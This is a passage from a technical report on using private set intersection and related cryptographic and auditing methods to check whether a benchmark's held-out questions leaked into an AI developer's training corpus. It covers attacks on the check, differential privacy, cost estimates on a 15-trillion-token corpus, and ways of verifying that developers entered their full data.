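The parties could use circuit PSI to reveal only whether the number of leaked questions has reached some threshold. One such answer reveals very little, but repeated answers can still identify questions. Suppose the threshold is ten and the developer learns the answer each time. It puts its 1,024 candidate questions in a fixed order and uses binary search to find, in about ten runs, the smallest number it must enter from the start of the list to get a yes. The last question in that smallest set must be on the test.

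The candidates before that one contain exactly nine matches. The developer can enter those with any other candidate, and the answer will be yes if the new one is on the test. This works only if at least ten candidates match, so a threshold protects a test from a developer that has found only a few of its questions. Rounding the count to the nearest ten has the same weakness, because the developer can look for the point where the rounded figure changes.

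The drawback for the evaluator is that the result is very coarse. With a threshold of 1%, a test set with 1.1% of its questions leaked gives the same result as one with 60% leaked.

### Limiting the number of runs

Limiting the number of runs leaves each result exact. If one of 1,024 candidates is on the test, five runs can narrow the search to 32 candidates, but no further. Raguso and colleagues warn against setting the limit just below what the best known attack needs, since attacks tend to improve. They recommend basing the limit on a proof of how many runs any attack would need.

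A party can get around a limit on runs by using several identities. For example, a developer could have a subsidiary or a friendly start-up request further runs. The evaluator would do better to set one limit for each held-out set, shared by all developers, and to replace the questions once the runs are used up. But a developer with several new models a year, each trained on a different corpus, may then run out of checks or force the evaluator to keep writing new questions.

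If the evaluator has a large pool of questions, it could also draw a new random sample for each run. The count might then drop only because the new sample leaves out the question the developer was looking for. But the evaluator's own results would also vary by chance from sample to sample.

### Fixing and approving the sets in advance

The attacks above depend on changing a set between runs. Goel and colleagues designed a protocol in which each party first publishes a commitment, a 32-byte value that fixes its set without revealing it. The receiver must then use exactly that set in every run. The sender cannot add elements to its set but may be able to leave some out.

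The protocol takes 1.22 to 1.98 times as long as ordinary vector-OLE PSI and sends 1.57 to 2.04 times as much data, but the result is no less accurate. If the evaluator is the receiver, the protocol would stop it from entering different passages for different developers. A developer could still carry out the halving attack if the evaluator publishes the counts, by committing to a set containing all 1,024 candidates and leaving half of them out of the first run.

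A commitment also does not show what the evaluator's set contains. An evaluator that commits to the text of a novel from the start can search for it in every run. Falzon and Tang discuss authorised PSI, in which a trusted third party approves elements beforehand and the protocol ignores the rest. An auditor could read the held-out questions and approve only genuine ones. This would protect the developer much better against searches for other texts, but one more organisation would have seen the test.

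### Giving the result to someone else

The parties could also have the protocol send its result to an auditor, who would see the exact count but neither set. The auditor could then tell the public whether the score was reliable. However, the evaluator would have to accept the auditor's verdict, and every public verdict gives the developer some information, just as a threshold does.

The arrangement depends on the auditor keeping the count secret. Raguso and colleagues warn that such assumptions can fail because of a subpoena, pressure from a regulator, or a single administrator's access. A developer worried about copyright claims may be little better off if the auditor holds the records instead of the evaluator, because a court can order the auditor to disclose them.

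### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single element from a published figure. It does this by adding random noise to the figure. Take two versions $S$ and $S'$ of a test that differ in one question. A method $M$ of reporting the count satisfies differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every possible result $r$,

$$\Pr[M(S)=r] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')=r]$$

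and the same holds with $S$ and $S'$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no result is more than 1.65 times as likely with one version as with the other. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection but needs more noise.

The noise added to a count usually comes from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. Its scale $b$ is the most that one question can change the count, divided by $\varepsilon$, and the noise is more than $t$ in either direction with probability $e^{-t/b}$. The parties should count leaked questions instead of n-grams because one question changes the count of questions by at most 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $b$ is then 2, and the noisy count is within about 6 of the true count 95% of the time. A single question of 1,000 tokens has 988 13-grams, so the same 95% bound for a count of 13-grams would be about 5,900.

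If 5 questions in a 1,000-question test have leaked, the reported count would usually lie between −1 and 11. A clean test would usually give a count between −6 and 6, so the evaluator could not tell whether anything had leaked. This matters little for the score, because five leaked questions can raise it by at most half a percentage point. If 200 questions have leaked, the count would usually lie between 194 and 206, and the evaluator would know that about a fifth of the test was compromised.

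Correcting the score is harder because the evaluator needs both a count and a sum. In the earlier example of a 500-question test, a count of 100 and a sum of 95 gave a corrected score of 64%. If the two figures split the privacy parameter equally, each has noise of up to about 12, so the same report would be consistent with corrected scores from about 62% to 69%.

The noise makes a single halving search almost useless. The developer has to distinguish a count of 1 from a count of 0, and would guess correctly only 61% of the time. Its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is about 0.7%. But it could repeat each run many times and average the results, because the noise tends to cancel out. To prevent this, the parties have to divide the privacy parameter among all the runs they allow, which increases the noise in each one. With a total of 0.5, a test of 1,000 questions would give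 these results 95% of the time:

| Runs allowed | Noise in each run | Reported count, 5 leaked | Reported count, 200 leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 6 | −1 to 11 | 194 to 206 |
| 10 | Up to 60 | −55 to 65 | 140 to 260 |
| 30 | Up to 180 | −175 to 185 | 20 to 380 |

The check should therefore use both noise and a limit on runs. An evaluator could still detect a serious leak with one or two noisy checks per held-out set, but would learn almost nothing from thirty.

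Jiang and colleagues tested an attack on noisy counts from the Taobao data. The attack treats each person's membership as a probability and accepts some wrong guesses. With the noise, it found fewer members and made more mistakes, but it still worked to some extent. They scaled the noise to 30 runs, as in the last row of the table, but many of their groups were probably far larger than a test set, and noise that would hide a count of 5 hardly changes a count of several thousand.

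Who should add the noise depends on whose data needs protection. If the aim is only to protect the questions from the developer, the evaluator can learn the exact count, use it to correct the score, and add noise to the figures it publishes. To protect the corpus from the evaluator, the protocol must add the noise before the evaluator sees the result, which requires secure computation such as circuit PSI.

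Even then, the noise hides only whether a single passage is in the developer's training data. If the evaluator fills a 1,000-question set with passages from a novel and the protocol reports 950 matches, noise of up to 6 does not hide the novel's presence. Hiding a whole document would require enough noise to cover all 1,000 possible matches. At the same privacy parameter, that noise could reach about 6,000, and the evaluator could no longer detect even a leak of the complete test.

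## What would the check cost on a frontier training corpus?

In a contamination check, the developer's set is far larger than the evaluator's. Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each. Each question contains 188 13-grams, so the evaluator enters 188,000 elements. A training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size Meta reported for Llama 3 in 2024, has about 15 trillion 13-grams, or 80 million for each of the evaluator's. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025. A corpus of that size would make the developer's costs 2.4 times as high as those given below.

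The developer has to process all of these n-grams, even though only a few could match. If the protocol let the developer skip some passages, the remaining ones would reveal where the test questions were.

### A first estimate

In the OPRF form of Diffie-Hellman PSI, the developer computes a keyed hash of every n-gram in its corpus and sends the list to the evaluator. Modern versions use elliptic curves, which give the same security with smaller numbers. If one elliptic-curve operation takes 50 microseconds, 15 trillion of them take about 208,000 core-hours. A developer with 10,000 cores would finish in about 21 hours.

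The developer can cut each keyed hash to 13 bytes before sending it. At that length, the chance of any accidental match between a test n-gram and a different corpus n-gram is less than one in a trillion. The list takes up 195 terabytes, about three times as much as the text of the corpus, because each token starts a new n-gram. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry it in 43 hours, or the developer could ship it on ten large hard disks. Protection against cheating may require hashes of 16 to 32 bytes, which would raise the total to between 240 and 480 terabytes.

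At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour and 5 cents per gigabyte sent, the check would cost about $10,400 for computing and about $9,750 for data transfer. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 25 million GPU-hours if each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, training would cost $50 million, and the check would add about 0.04% to that.

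An ordinary overlap scan, like the one in the protocol by Zhang and colleagues, would need about 420 core-hours and cost $21 if looking up one corpus n-gram takes a tenth of a microsecond. The private version takes about 500 times as much computing, but its total cost is still small for a company that trains frontier models. The engineers' time would probably cost more than the computing, since they have to gather every dataset used at every stage of training and process it all the same way.

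Some of the options discussed earlier would make the check considerably more expensive. Entering each 13-gram thirteen times, to allow for one changed word, would raise the totals to 2.7 million core-hours and 2.5 petabytes. Revealing only a count and a sum, with protection against cheating, could cost even more. At 13 cents per million items, the protocol by Miao and colleagues would cost almost $2 million for 15 trillion items.

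### Measured speeds

The assumed 50 microseconds is close to what researchers have measured. In *Finding Balance in Unbalanced PSI*, Lin, Liu and colleagues prepared a set of 16.8 million items with a Diffie-Hellman OPRF in 915 seconds on one thread, or 55 microseconds per item. The time includes some further processing for private lookups. At this speed, the corpus would take 227,000 core-hours.

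Developers also own many GPUs, which can perform elliptic-curve operations in large batches. *gECC* (Xiong, 2025) presents software designed for this. A developer might finish the check sooner by using its GPUs, but it would have to take them away from training.

The faster protocols based on oblivious transfer or vector-OLE normally require the developer to reprocess its corpus for every evaluator. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Unbalanced Private Set Intersection from Client-Independent Relaxed Oblivious PRF*. Their faster version prepared 268 million items in 220 seconds on one thread of a desktop computer, or 0.8 microseconds per item. At that rate, the whole corpus would take 3,400 core-hours, or about $170.

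Wang and colleagues also send less data. They store a 32-bit fingerprint of each keyed hash in a cuckoo filter, a compact table similar to a Bloom filter. This reduces the data to 4.2 bytes per item, or 63 terabytes for the corpus. Each lookup has about a one in 500 million chance of a false match, so the chance of any false match among 188,000 lookups is about one in 3,000.

The saving comes with weaker security. The protocol protects only against semi-honest parties, and Wang and colleagues state that it cannot be directly extended to malicious ones. A developer under suspicion could therefore falsify its messages as well as leave documents out.

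All these figures assume the cost per item stays the same at a much larger scale. The largest of these tests used 268 million items, which is 1/56,000 of the corpus. Experiments with a billion items per side suggest that memory may become a bigger problem than cryptography. *A Plug-n-Play Framework for Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-sized Sets* describes an earlier test that took 34.2 hours on two servers, each with less than 16 gigabytes of memory. The servers spent 30 of those hours sorting items into bins. Even comparing plain hashes, which is insecure, took 74 minutes.

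Badrinarayanan and colleagues at Visa reduced the private comparison to 83 minutes by spreading it over clusters of computers. Each party hashes its items and divides them into bins by hash value. It adds dummy items until all the bins are the same size, because bins of different sizes would reveal something about the data. The computers can then run an ordinary PSI protocol on each pair of bins independently.

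A developer could divide its corpus in the same way. It would also have to remove duplicates from the list, because identical n-grams have identical keyed hashes and the evaluator could otherwise count how often each one occurred. Finding duplicates among 15 trillion entries is a large sorting job, which the estimates above do not include.

### Sending less data with homomorphic encryption

Much of the research on unbalanced PSI aims to avoid sending the long list. For example, a phone that checks which of its contacts use a messaging service cannot download data about every user. *Fast Private Set Intersection from Homomorphic Encryption* (Chen, Laine and Rindal, 2017) solved this problem with a form of encryption that lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

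In the basic version, the evaluator encrypts each item $y$ and sends it to the developer, who computes

$$d = r\prod_{x \in X}(y - x)$$

where $X$ is the developer's set and $r$ is a random number other than zero. The developer works on the encrypted $y$, so it never sees $y$ or the result. The evaluator decrypts $d$ and gets zero if $y$ is in the set, because one of the factors is then zero.

The corpus items in the earlier example were 3, 8 and 6. For the question 3, the product is (3 − 3)(3 − 8)(3 − 6), which is 0. For the question 2, it is (2 − 3)(2 − 8)(2 − 6), which is −24. The evaluator could learn something about the corpus from −24, but multiplying it by $r$ turns it into a random number. As in Diffie-Hellman PSI, the calculations are modulo a prime.

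This version is far too slow, because the developer has to compare every question with every passage. Long chains of multiplications are a further problem. Each one adds noise to the encrypted number, and too much noise makes it impossible to decrypt. Encryption that tolerates longer chains is larger and slower. Chen and colleagues therefore made several changes:

1. The evaluator packs thousands of items into one encrypted message, and the developer's operations act on all of them at once.
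2. The parties sort their items into 8,192 bins by cuckoo hashing, as in the earlier protocol based on oblivious transfer, and the developer pads its bins to equal size. Only items in the same bin need comparing.
3. The developer multiplies out the product for each bin in advance, which gives a polynomial in $y$. The evaluator sends encrypted powers such as $y$, $y^2$ and $y^4$ along with each item, so the developer can build the higher powers with shorter chains of multiplications.
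4. The developer splits each bin into as many as 256 parts and answers for each part separately. This makes the polynomials shorter but increases the number of replies.
5. The developer converts the encrypted replies to a smaller format, which reduces them to 15–20% of their original size.

With these changes, the protocol took 107 seconds on one thread, including 71 seconds of preparation, to compare 5,535 items with 16.8 million. The parties exchanged 12.5 megabytes, whereas a leading protocol based on oblivious transfer required 480 megabytes. But the items were only 32 bits long, too short to tell 15 trillion n-grams apart.

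Later versions handled longer items and larger sets. *Labeled PSI from Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Malicious Security* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) added an OPRF step that protects the larger set against a cheating evaluator. *Labeled PSI from Homomorphic Encryption with Reduced Computation and Communication* (Cong, Cruz Moreno and colleagues, 2021) improved the choice of powers the evaluator sends.

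They treated the choice as a postage-stamp puzzle, in which a few denominations must make up every total with as few stamps as possible. Stamps worth 1, 3 and 4 can make any total from 1 to 8 with at most two stamps. So if the evaluator sends $y$, $y^3$ and $y^4$, the developer can compute every power up to $y^8$ with at most one multiplication each. If the evaluator sent $y$, $y^2$ and $y^4$ instead, the developer would need two multiplications to get $y^7$.

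Cong and colleagues compared 1,024 items against 268 million in 7.8 seconds, after 3,680 seconds of preparation, using 24 threads for both steps. The parties exchanged only 6 megabytes. Another version, tested with 210 items against 67 million, sent less than a megabyte, but the comparison took 27 minutes.

More recent work has sped up small, repeated requests. *Recurrent Private Set Intersection for Unbalanced Databases with Cuckoo Hashing* (Chielle and Maniatakos, 2025) targets tasks like email filtering, where each new message brings a few items to compare with the same large list. It reports 20 milliseconds per comparison on a fast network and 240 on a slower one.

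For a contamination check, however, computing time matters more than the bandwidth that homomorphic encryption saves. Wang and colleagues compared their protocol with two recent homomorphic ones on 11,041 items against 16.8 million. The one that sent the least data needed 6 megabytes but took 5,144 seconds to prepare. Their own sent 68 megabytes and took 14 seconds. A phone user might prefer to send less data, but an evaluator and a developer with fast connections would probably prefer the faster protocol.

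### Private lookups

The evaluator could look up single entries in the developer's list with private information retrieval (PIR) instead of downloading the whole list. PIR lets a client fetch a database entry without revealing to the server which one it fetched. Lin and colleagues combined PIR with a Diffie-Hellman OPRF. The evaluator first obtains the keyed hash of its n-gram, then privately fetches the part of the developer's list where that hash would be.

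For a list of 268 million entries, the evaluator first downloads 31 megabytes of auxiliary data, which it can reuse. Each lookup then takes about half a second of the developer's computing time and 1.1 megabytes of messages. The computation per lookup grows in proportion to the list, while the messages grow with its square root. On the full corpus, one lookup would take almost nine hours on one thread and 250 megabytes of messages. Looking up all 188,000 of the evaluator's items would take about 48 terabytes of messages, not much less than the size of Wang and colleagues' compact list.

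Extrapolating each protocol's measured results to 15 trillion n-grams gives these rough costs, with each thread counted as a core:

| Protocol | Preparing the corpus | Data sent in advance | Comparing one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3,400 core-hours | 63 TB | Less than 1 core-hour |
| Lin and colleagues, one lookup at a time | 227,000 core-hours | 7 GB | 1.6 million core-hours, 48 TB |
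| Cong and colleagues | 1.4 million core-hours | None | 2,900 core-hours |

Lin and colleagues also grouped lookups, which made 64 of them about ten times faster but required twelve times as much data in advance. The last figure for Cong and colleagues assumes the work does not grow with the size of the test set. In the 2017 experiments, doubling the smaller set added only 8% to the comparison time, but 188,000 n-grams are far more than anyone has tested, so the true figure could be higher.

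A developer might still prefer the slower protocols because they keep the list on the developer's computers. An evaluator that downloads the list has a permanent, scrambled copy of the corpus. If the developer's key leaked, the evaluator could test any number of novels or medical records against that copy. Avoiding this risk might be worth the roughly $69,000 that preparation for the homomorphic protocol would cost at the assumed price.

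### Matching systems already in use

Checking passwords against leaked ones is the best-known large application of unbalanced PSI. Lin and colleagues estimate that their protocol could check one password against a database of 4.3 billion in about four seconds on a single core, if the user stores 240 megabytes of auxiliary data. Earlier protocols would take more than 400 seconds. A training corpus has 3,500 times as many entries as the password database, and a test set has 188,000 items to look up instead of one.

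Password services can save work by dividing the database into buckets of about a million entries and searching only the bucket the user reveals. The server learns a little about the password, but roughly a million candidates remain.

For a test set, the same shortcut would let the developer recognise any test question it already had. With a million entries per bucket, the corpus would fill about 14 million buckets, and the evaluator's 188,000 n-grams would fall into at most 1.3% of them. The developer could check whether all of a text's n-grams fall into the buckets the evaluator asked for, and an unrelated text of 200 tokens would have practically no chance of passing.

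DNA-synthesis screening is closer to n-gram matching. SecureDNA, a free screening service, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a database of dangerous sequences. It divides each order into short overlapping pieces and compares their keyed hashes using an OPRF, which keeps both the customer's design and the database private. So the method works in practice for overlapping pieces of text-like data. But a gene order is usually thousands of letters long, so the customer's input is billions of times smaller than a training corpus.

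### Reusing the developer's work

With a Diffie-Hellman OPRF or the protocol by Wang and colleagues, the developer can prepare its list once, which is its largest expense, and reuse it for every benchmark. Each new evaluator then needs only that list and keyed hashes of its own n-grams. In tests by Wang and colleagues, comparing 65,536 new items with 268 million prepared ones took about two seconds on an ordinary connection. Twenty evaluators could therefore share a preparation cost of $11,000 or less, though each would still have to receive the list.

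The developer could also reuse much of the list for its next model. If the new corpus is the old one plus 3 trillion tokens, the developer has to process only the added tokens, which takes about 42,000 core-hours at 50 microseconds per n-gram.

Reuse is safer in some protocols than in others. Chen and colleagues warn against using the same hash functions for more than one run of their protocol. Someone who knew the functions and could influence the test set might choose items that make the cuckoo hashing fail, and the failure could reveal information about the other questions. The developer can reuse its preparation if both sides rule out such an attack.

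A dishonest developer could also use different lists for different evaluators. Lin and colleagues outline a defence in which the developer commits to its database and proves that each answer comes from it, but they note that the proof can take several times as long as the answer. Wang and colleagues describe another design, which lets the evaluator verify the keyed hashes it receives. That design sends 63 megabytes for 1,024 items, while their own protocol sends less than one megabyte. At that rate, the verifiable design would send about 12 gigabytes for 188,000 items, which is still small compared with the developer's list.

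### Comparing only part of the corpus

The developer can use the tile arrangement from *Data Portraits* to reduce both its computation and the size of the list without missing any complete copy. Tiles of 13 tokens reduce the computation to 16,000 core-hours and the list to 15 terabytes, and the check still finds any copied run of at least 25 tokens.

Sampling can save much more. Both parties apply the same hash function to their n-grams and keep only those whose hash falls in the lowest thousandth of the possible values, so a shared n-gram is either in both samples or in neither. The developer needs 208 core-hours instead of 208,000 and sends 195 gigabytes instead of 195 terabytes. The evaluator is left with about 188 n-grams.

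Each copied question has 188 chances to appear in the sample. If the parties keep a fraction $p$ of the n-grams, the probability of finding at least one match from $k$ completely copied questions is

$$1-(1-p)^{188k}$$

assuming that the questions have no n-grams in common. The following table shows how the costs and the chance of detection change:

| Share kept | Core-hours | Data sent | Chance of finding one copied question | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
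|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,000 | 195 TB | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 20,800 | 19.5 TB | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,080 | 2 TB | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 195 GB | 17% | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21 | 19.5 GB | 2% | 17% |

Keeping one n-gram in 100 looks like a good compromise, since it would cost around $200 and still find most single copies. Partial copies are easier to miss. A copied run of 20 tokens has only eight 13-grams, so the same sample would find it 8% of the time.

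Other ways of sampling work less well. If the developer chose one document in 100 at random, the check would have a 99% chance of missing a question that appeared in only one document, because the sample would include either all of the question's n-grams or none of them. If the evaluator reduced its set but the developer did not, the developer would still have to process the entire corpus.

A sample can also show roughly how much of the test has leaked. If the corpus contains 300 of the 1,000 questions and one n-gram in 1,000 is sampled, about 56 of the evaluator's 188 sampled n-grams would match, giving an estimated leaked share of 30%, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. But most leaked questions would have no n-gram in the sample, so the evaluator could not remove them all and recalculate the score. The evaluator would also need to remove stock phrases beforehand, because a single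 chance match affects the result more in a small sample.

The parties must choose the hash function after the developer has fixed its corpus. A developer that knew the function in advance could train on the test and change only the n-grams that would enter the sample. At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, 83% of the questions would need no change, and most of the others would need one word changed.

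The developer also must not choose the function alone afterwards. If ten questions had leaked, a randomly chosen function would miss all of them 15% of the time, so the developer would need about seven attempts on average to find one that showed no contamination. Both parties should therefore contribute to a random number that determines the function, with neither able to change its contribution after seeing the other's.

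## How could anyone tell that the developer entered its real training data?

A developer can pass even a maliciously secure PSI check by leaving contaminated documents out of the data it enters. It has a reason to do this because high benchmark scores attract customers and investors, and it runs little risk because nobody outside the company knows what the training corpus contained.

### What developers have done with test results

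No developer has yet had the chance to cheat in a PSI contamination check. The nearest evidence comes from developers that chose which of their scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million contests on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The contests covered 243 models from 42 providers. The paper found that some companies tested many versions of a model anonymously and then published the score of only one. Meta had 27 versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

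Picking the best score from several versions of a model raises the published score even if the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

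Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this, saying that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlapped, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. It also objected to a simulation in which ten versions added about 100 points, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated scores. Their paper also gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, which is hard to reconcile with 100 points for ten. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise.

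The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but no one disputes that the practice occurs. Arena said that if a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites his remarks as an example of how benchmarks become a marketing tool.

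Outsiders rarely have a second result to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2% only one party had reported a score. Developers' own reports were the most likely to lack the details needed to repeat a test.

None of this shows that developers would lie about their training data. But leaving documents out of a PSI check is similar to leaving out bad scores, because everything the developer does enter is real. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, and the same remedy may help here. If developers could run contamination checks privately and announce only the clean ones, the announcements would mean little, so the parties should register each check publicly before they run it.

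### Honest, careless and dishonest developers

An honest developer wants to know whether contamination has inflated its scores, so it enters its whole training corpus. In that case, the protocols in the earlier sections are enough.

A careless developer doesn't know everything it trained on. It might enter its web crawl but forget a batch of exercises from a contractor, or an internal snapshot like the codebase that ended up in Grok 4.5's training data. Better record-keeping would solve most of the problem, since the developer isn't trying to deceive anyone.

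A dishonest developer that knows it trained on the test set can remove exactly the documents containing test items from the data it enters. Catching this requires evidence that connects the data it entered to the model it released.

### Positive controls

The evaluator's easiest remedy is to add passages that any large corpus should contain, such as well-known encyclopedia articles, famous speeches and popular open-source code. If these positive controls don't match, the developer has probably not entered its whole corpus. Unlike the control paragraphs suggested earlier for detecting differences in text processing, which both sides knew, these controls have to be secret. PSI hides them along with the questions.

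Even an honest developer will lack some of the control passages, because developers filter their data and remove duplicates. The evaluator could reduce this problem by choosing passages that occur in several public corpora. Suppose the evaluator has 300 controls that would all match the full corpus. If the developer leaves out a random 1% of its documents, there is a 95% chance that at least one control will be missing. If it leaves out 10,000 documents from a corpus of ten billion, the chance falls to 0.03%. If the developer removes only documents that contain test questions, every control will still match.

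Controls are therefore useful mainly against carelessness. With some controls from each kind of source, the evaluator would notice if a developer had forgotten to enter all its program code. Fine-tuning data are harder to cover because much of the material is private, and the evaluator may not know any of it. The evaluator could ask the model to recite texts and use those it reproduces word for word as controls. If one of these had no match, the developer would need to explain why, but this would not prove an omission, since models can sometimes complete texts that were not in their training data.

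If the protocol reveals only a count, the evaluator can't tell how many of the matches are controls and how many are test questions. A private intersection-sum protocol solves this by letting the evaluator attach a 1 to each control and a 0 to everything else, so the sum over the matches is the number of controls that matched.

### Committing to the corpus

The developer could also fix its corpus in advance by publishing a commitment. For large amounts of data, this usually takes the form of a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. With eight documents, it works as follows:

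1. The developer adds a random string to each document and hashes the result, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, known as the root.
4. It publishes the root with the date.

Changing one character in any document would change the root. To prove later that the third document was in the tree, the developer shows the document, its random string and three hashes: the fourth document's, the one for the first pair and the one for the last four documents. Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. For ten billion documents, such a proof needs only 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte. Without the random strings, someone who saw the fourth document's hash could test guesses about its contents.

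Building the tree takes very little computation. The 15-trillion-token corpus in the earlier estimate is about 65 terabytes of text, which a single core hashing a gigabyte per second would get through in 18 hours.

A hash tree would help a careless developer most. The training software can add every file to the tree as it loads it, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during training, so the developer would have to keep publishing new root hashes.

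A dishonest developer can leave the test out of the tree and train on it anyway. But it has to decide this at the start, perhaps before it knows which evaluators will ask for a check, and it can't change what the tree contains later. If an employee leaks a training file, outsiders can ask the developer to prove that the file was in the tree, and a developer that left it out can't produce the hashes to do so.

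However, the root doesn't ensure that the developer uses the same documents in the PSI protocol. The protocol by Goel and colleagues holds the receiver to its exact committed set but may let the sender, which in a contamination check is the developer, leave elements out. Swapping the roles would hold the developer to its whole corpus, but the developer would then be the one to learn which questions matched.

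An auditor could instead pick random documents from the tree and have the developer show that their n-grams are in the list it sent to the evaluator. Like positive controls, these spot checks could easily miss a small omission. If the developer left out 1,000 of ten billion documents, a million checks would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. A zero-knowledge proof that the list covers the whole tree would rule out such omissions, but it would have to cover all 15 trillion n-grams.

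### Certified inputs

Authorised PSI, described earlier as a safeguard against evaluators who search for other texts, requires an authority to sign each approved element. Emiliano De Cristofaro and Gene Tsudik proposed it in 2010.

If an authority signed the passages in the developer's corpus, the developer couldn't add unapproved ones, but it could still hide contamination by leaving passages out. The authority would also have to certify that the corpus was complete, for example by signing the root of the hash tree, and to do so honestly it would need to know what went into the training run.

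*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) has a similar limit. An authority signs a dataset, and the developer uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its model is tied to that dataset without revealing the data or the weights. The system is meant for cases such as a hospital that wants a model's answers to come from approved patient records. Generating a proof takes less than a second because it doesn't cover the individual training steps. But even if the proof assures the hospital that the developer used the approved records, it doesn't show an evaluator that the developer used nothing else.

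### Training transcripts

To rule out undeclared data, the evaluator needs evidence about the training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer provide a transcript containing the data, the training code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A verifier then tests whether the data could have produced the checkpoints.

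A developer might try to invent a clean dataset after training and adjust the transcript to fit. To make this harder, the data determines the random seed for the run:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training documents, $\|$ joins two strings, and $r$ is a short random number that the developer picks. The seed sets the model's initial weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later changes one character in a document, the seed changes, and the transcript should show a completely different order.

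A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The verifier uses this to check the order of the training data. It samples 1% of the passages and checks that the timing of each improvement matches the passage's position in the transcript. This adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. If part of the transcript looks suspicious, the verifier can also repeat that part of the training and compare the resulting weights.

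Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and examined public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their methods caught invented checkpoints and transcripts stitched together from two runs. They were much weaker against hidden extra data, which is what matters for contamination. The sampling test can't find passages that the developer never declared. Retraining revealed the extra data in their experiments, but the smallest addition they tried was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. A held-out set of 1,000 questions with 200 tokens each is more than 100 times smaller. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest addition in a few segments.

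An evaluator has one advantage over an ordinary verifier, because it knows which hidden passages to look for. It could run its questions through the checkpoints and look for a sudden improvement. Choi and colleagues did not test this, and it is unknown whether a few copies of the questions in the training data would cause a visible jump between checkpoints.

The verifier must also see the data, the weights and the code, and have hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. An evaluator with that much access could search the corpus directly. Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to future work and suggest a shared, isolated computer cluster. Their defence against invented datasets doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance.

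### Training witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep the data on the developer's computers and monitor the run as it happens. Training consists of many small updates to the weights, each based on one batch of data. For each update, their software does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the batch and the optimiser's state (the running figures that help determine the size of the next step).
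2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. It makes a random draw that depends on these records, so the developer can't know beforehand which updates the software will check.
4. If the draw selects the update, usually with a probability of 1%, the software repeats it and compares the results.

The software signs each record and includes the previous record's hash in it, so the developer can't remove or rewrite a record later. For the largest model tested, which had 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

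The records support two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the developer used a sample, such as a test question. An exclusion query checks whether the developer left a sample out, and would expose a developer that falsely claims to have withheld it. According to Liu and Sharma, the system protects against both kinds of false claim if the verifier can see the training data. If the verifier has only the final model and the records, the system still protects against undeclared use of a test.

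The software answers such queries by hashing every run of a certain number of tokens in each batch, much like the n-grams in a PSI check. If the developer published these hashes, anyone could use them to test guesses about the corpus's contents, as with the Bloom filter in *Data Portraits*. The developer could instead keep the hashes private and enter them in a PSI protocol. Its set would then come from a record made during training, but it would still have to prove that it had entered all the hashes.

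The main weakness is the rate of checking. A dishonest developer could declare a clean batch and train on a different one. If the software repeats 1% of updates and always notices a false one, the chance of catching the developer is

$$1-0.99^k$$

where $k$ is the number of false updates:

| False updates | Chance of catching the developer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

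A single batch can hold a whole test. In the GPT-2 experiment by Choi and colleagues, each batch had about 490,000 tokens, enough for two copies of a 200,000-token held-out set. In the small models trained on copies of the MATH test, scores reached the ceiling at around 100 copies. A developer that spread 100 copies over 100 updates would have a 37% chance of escaping detection. One that trained on ten copies would probably escape, but would gain much less. Repeating more of the updates would make detection more likely but slow down training.

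If a developer could discard runs, it could keep retrying until no false update was caught. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register every attempt and treat an abandoned one as a failure.

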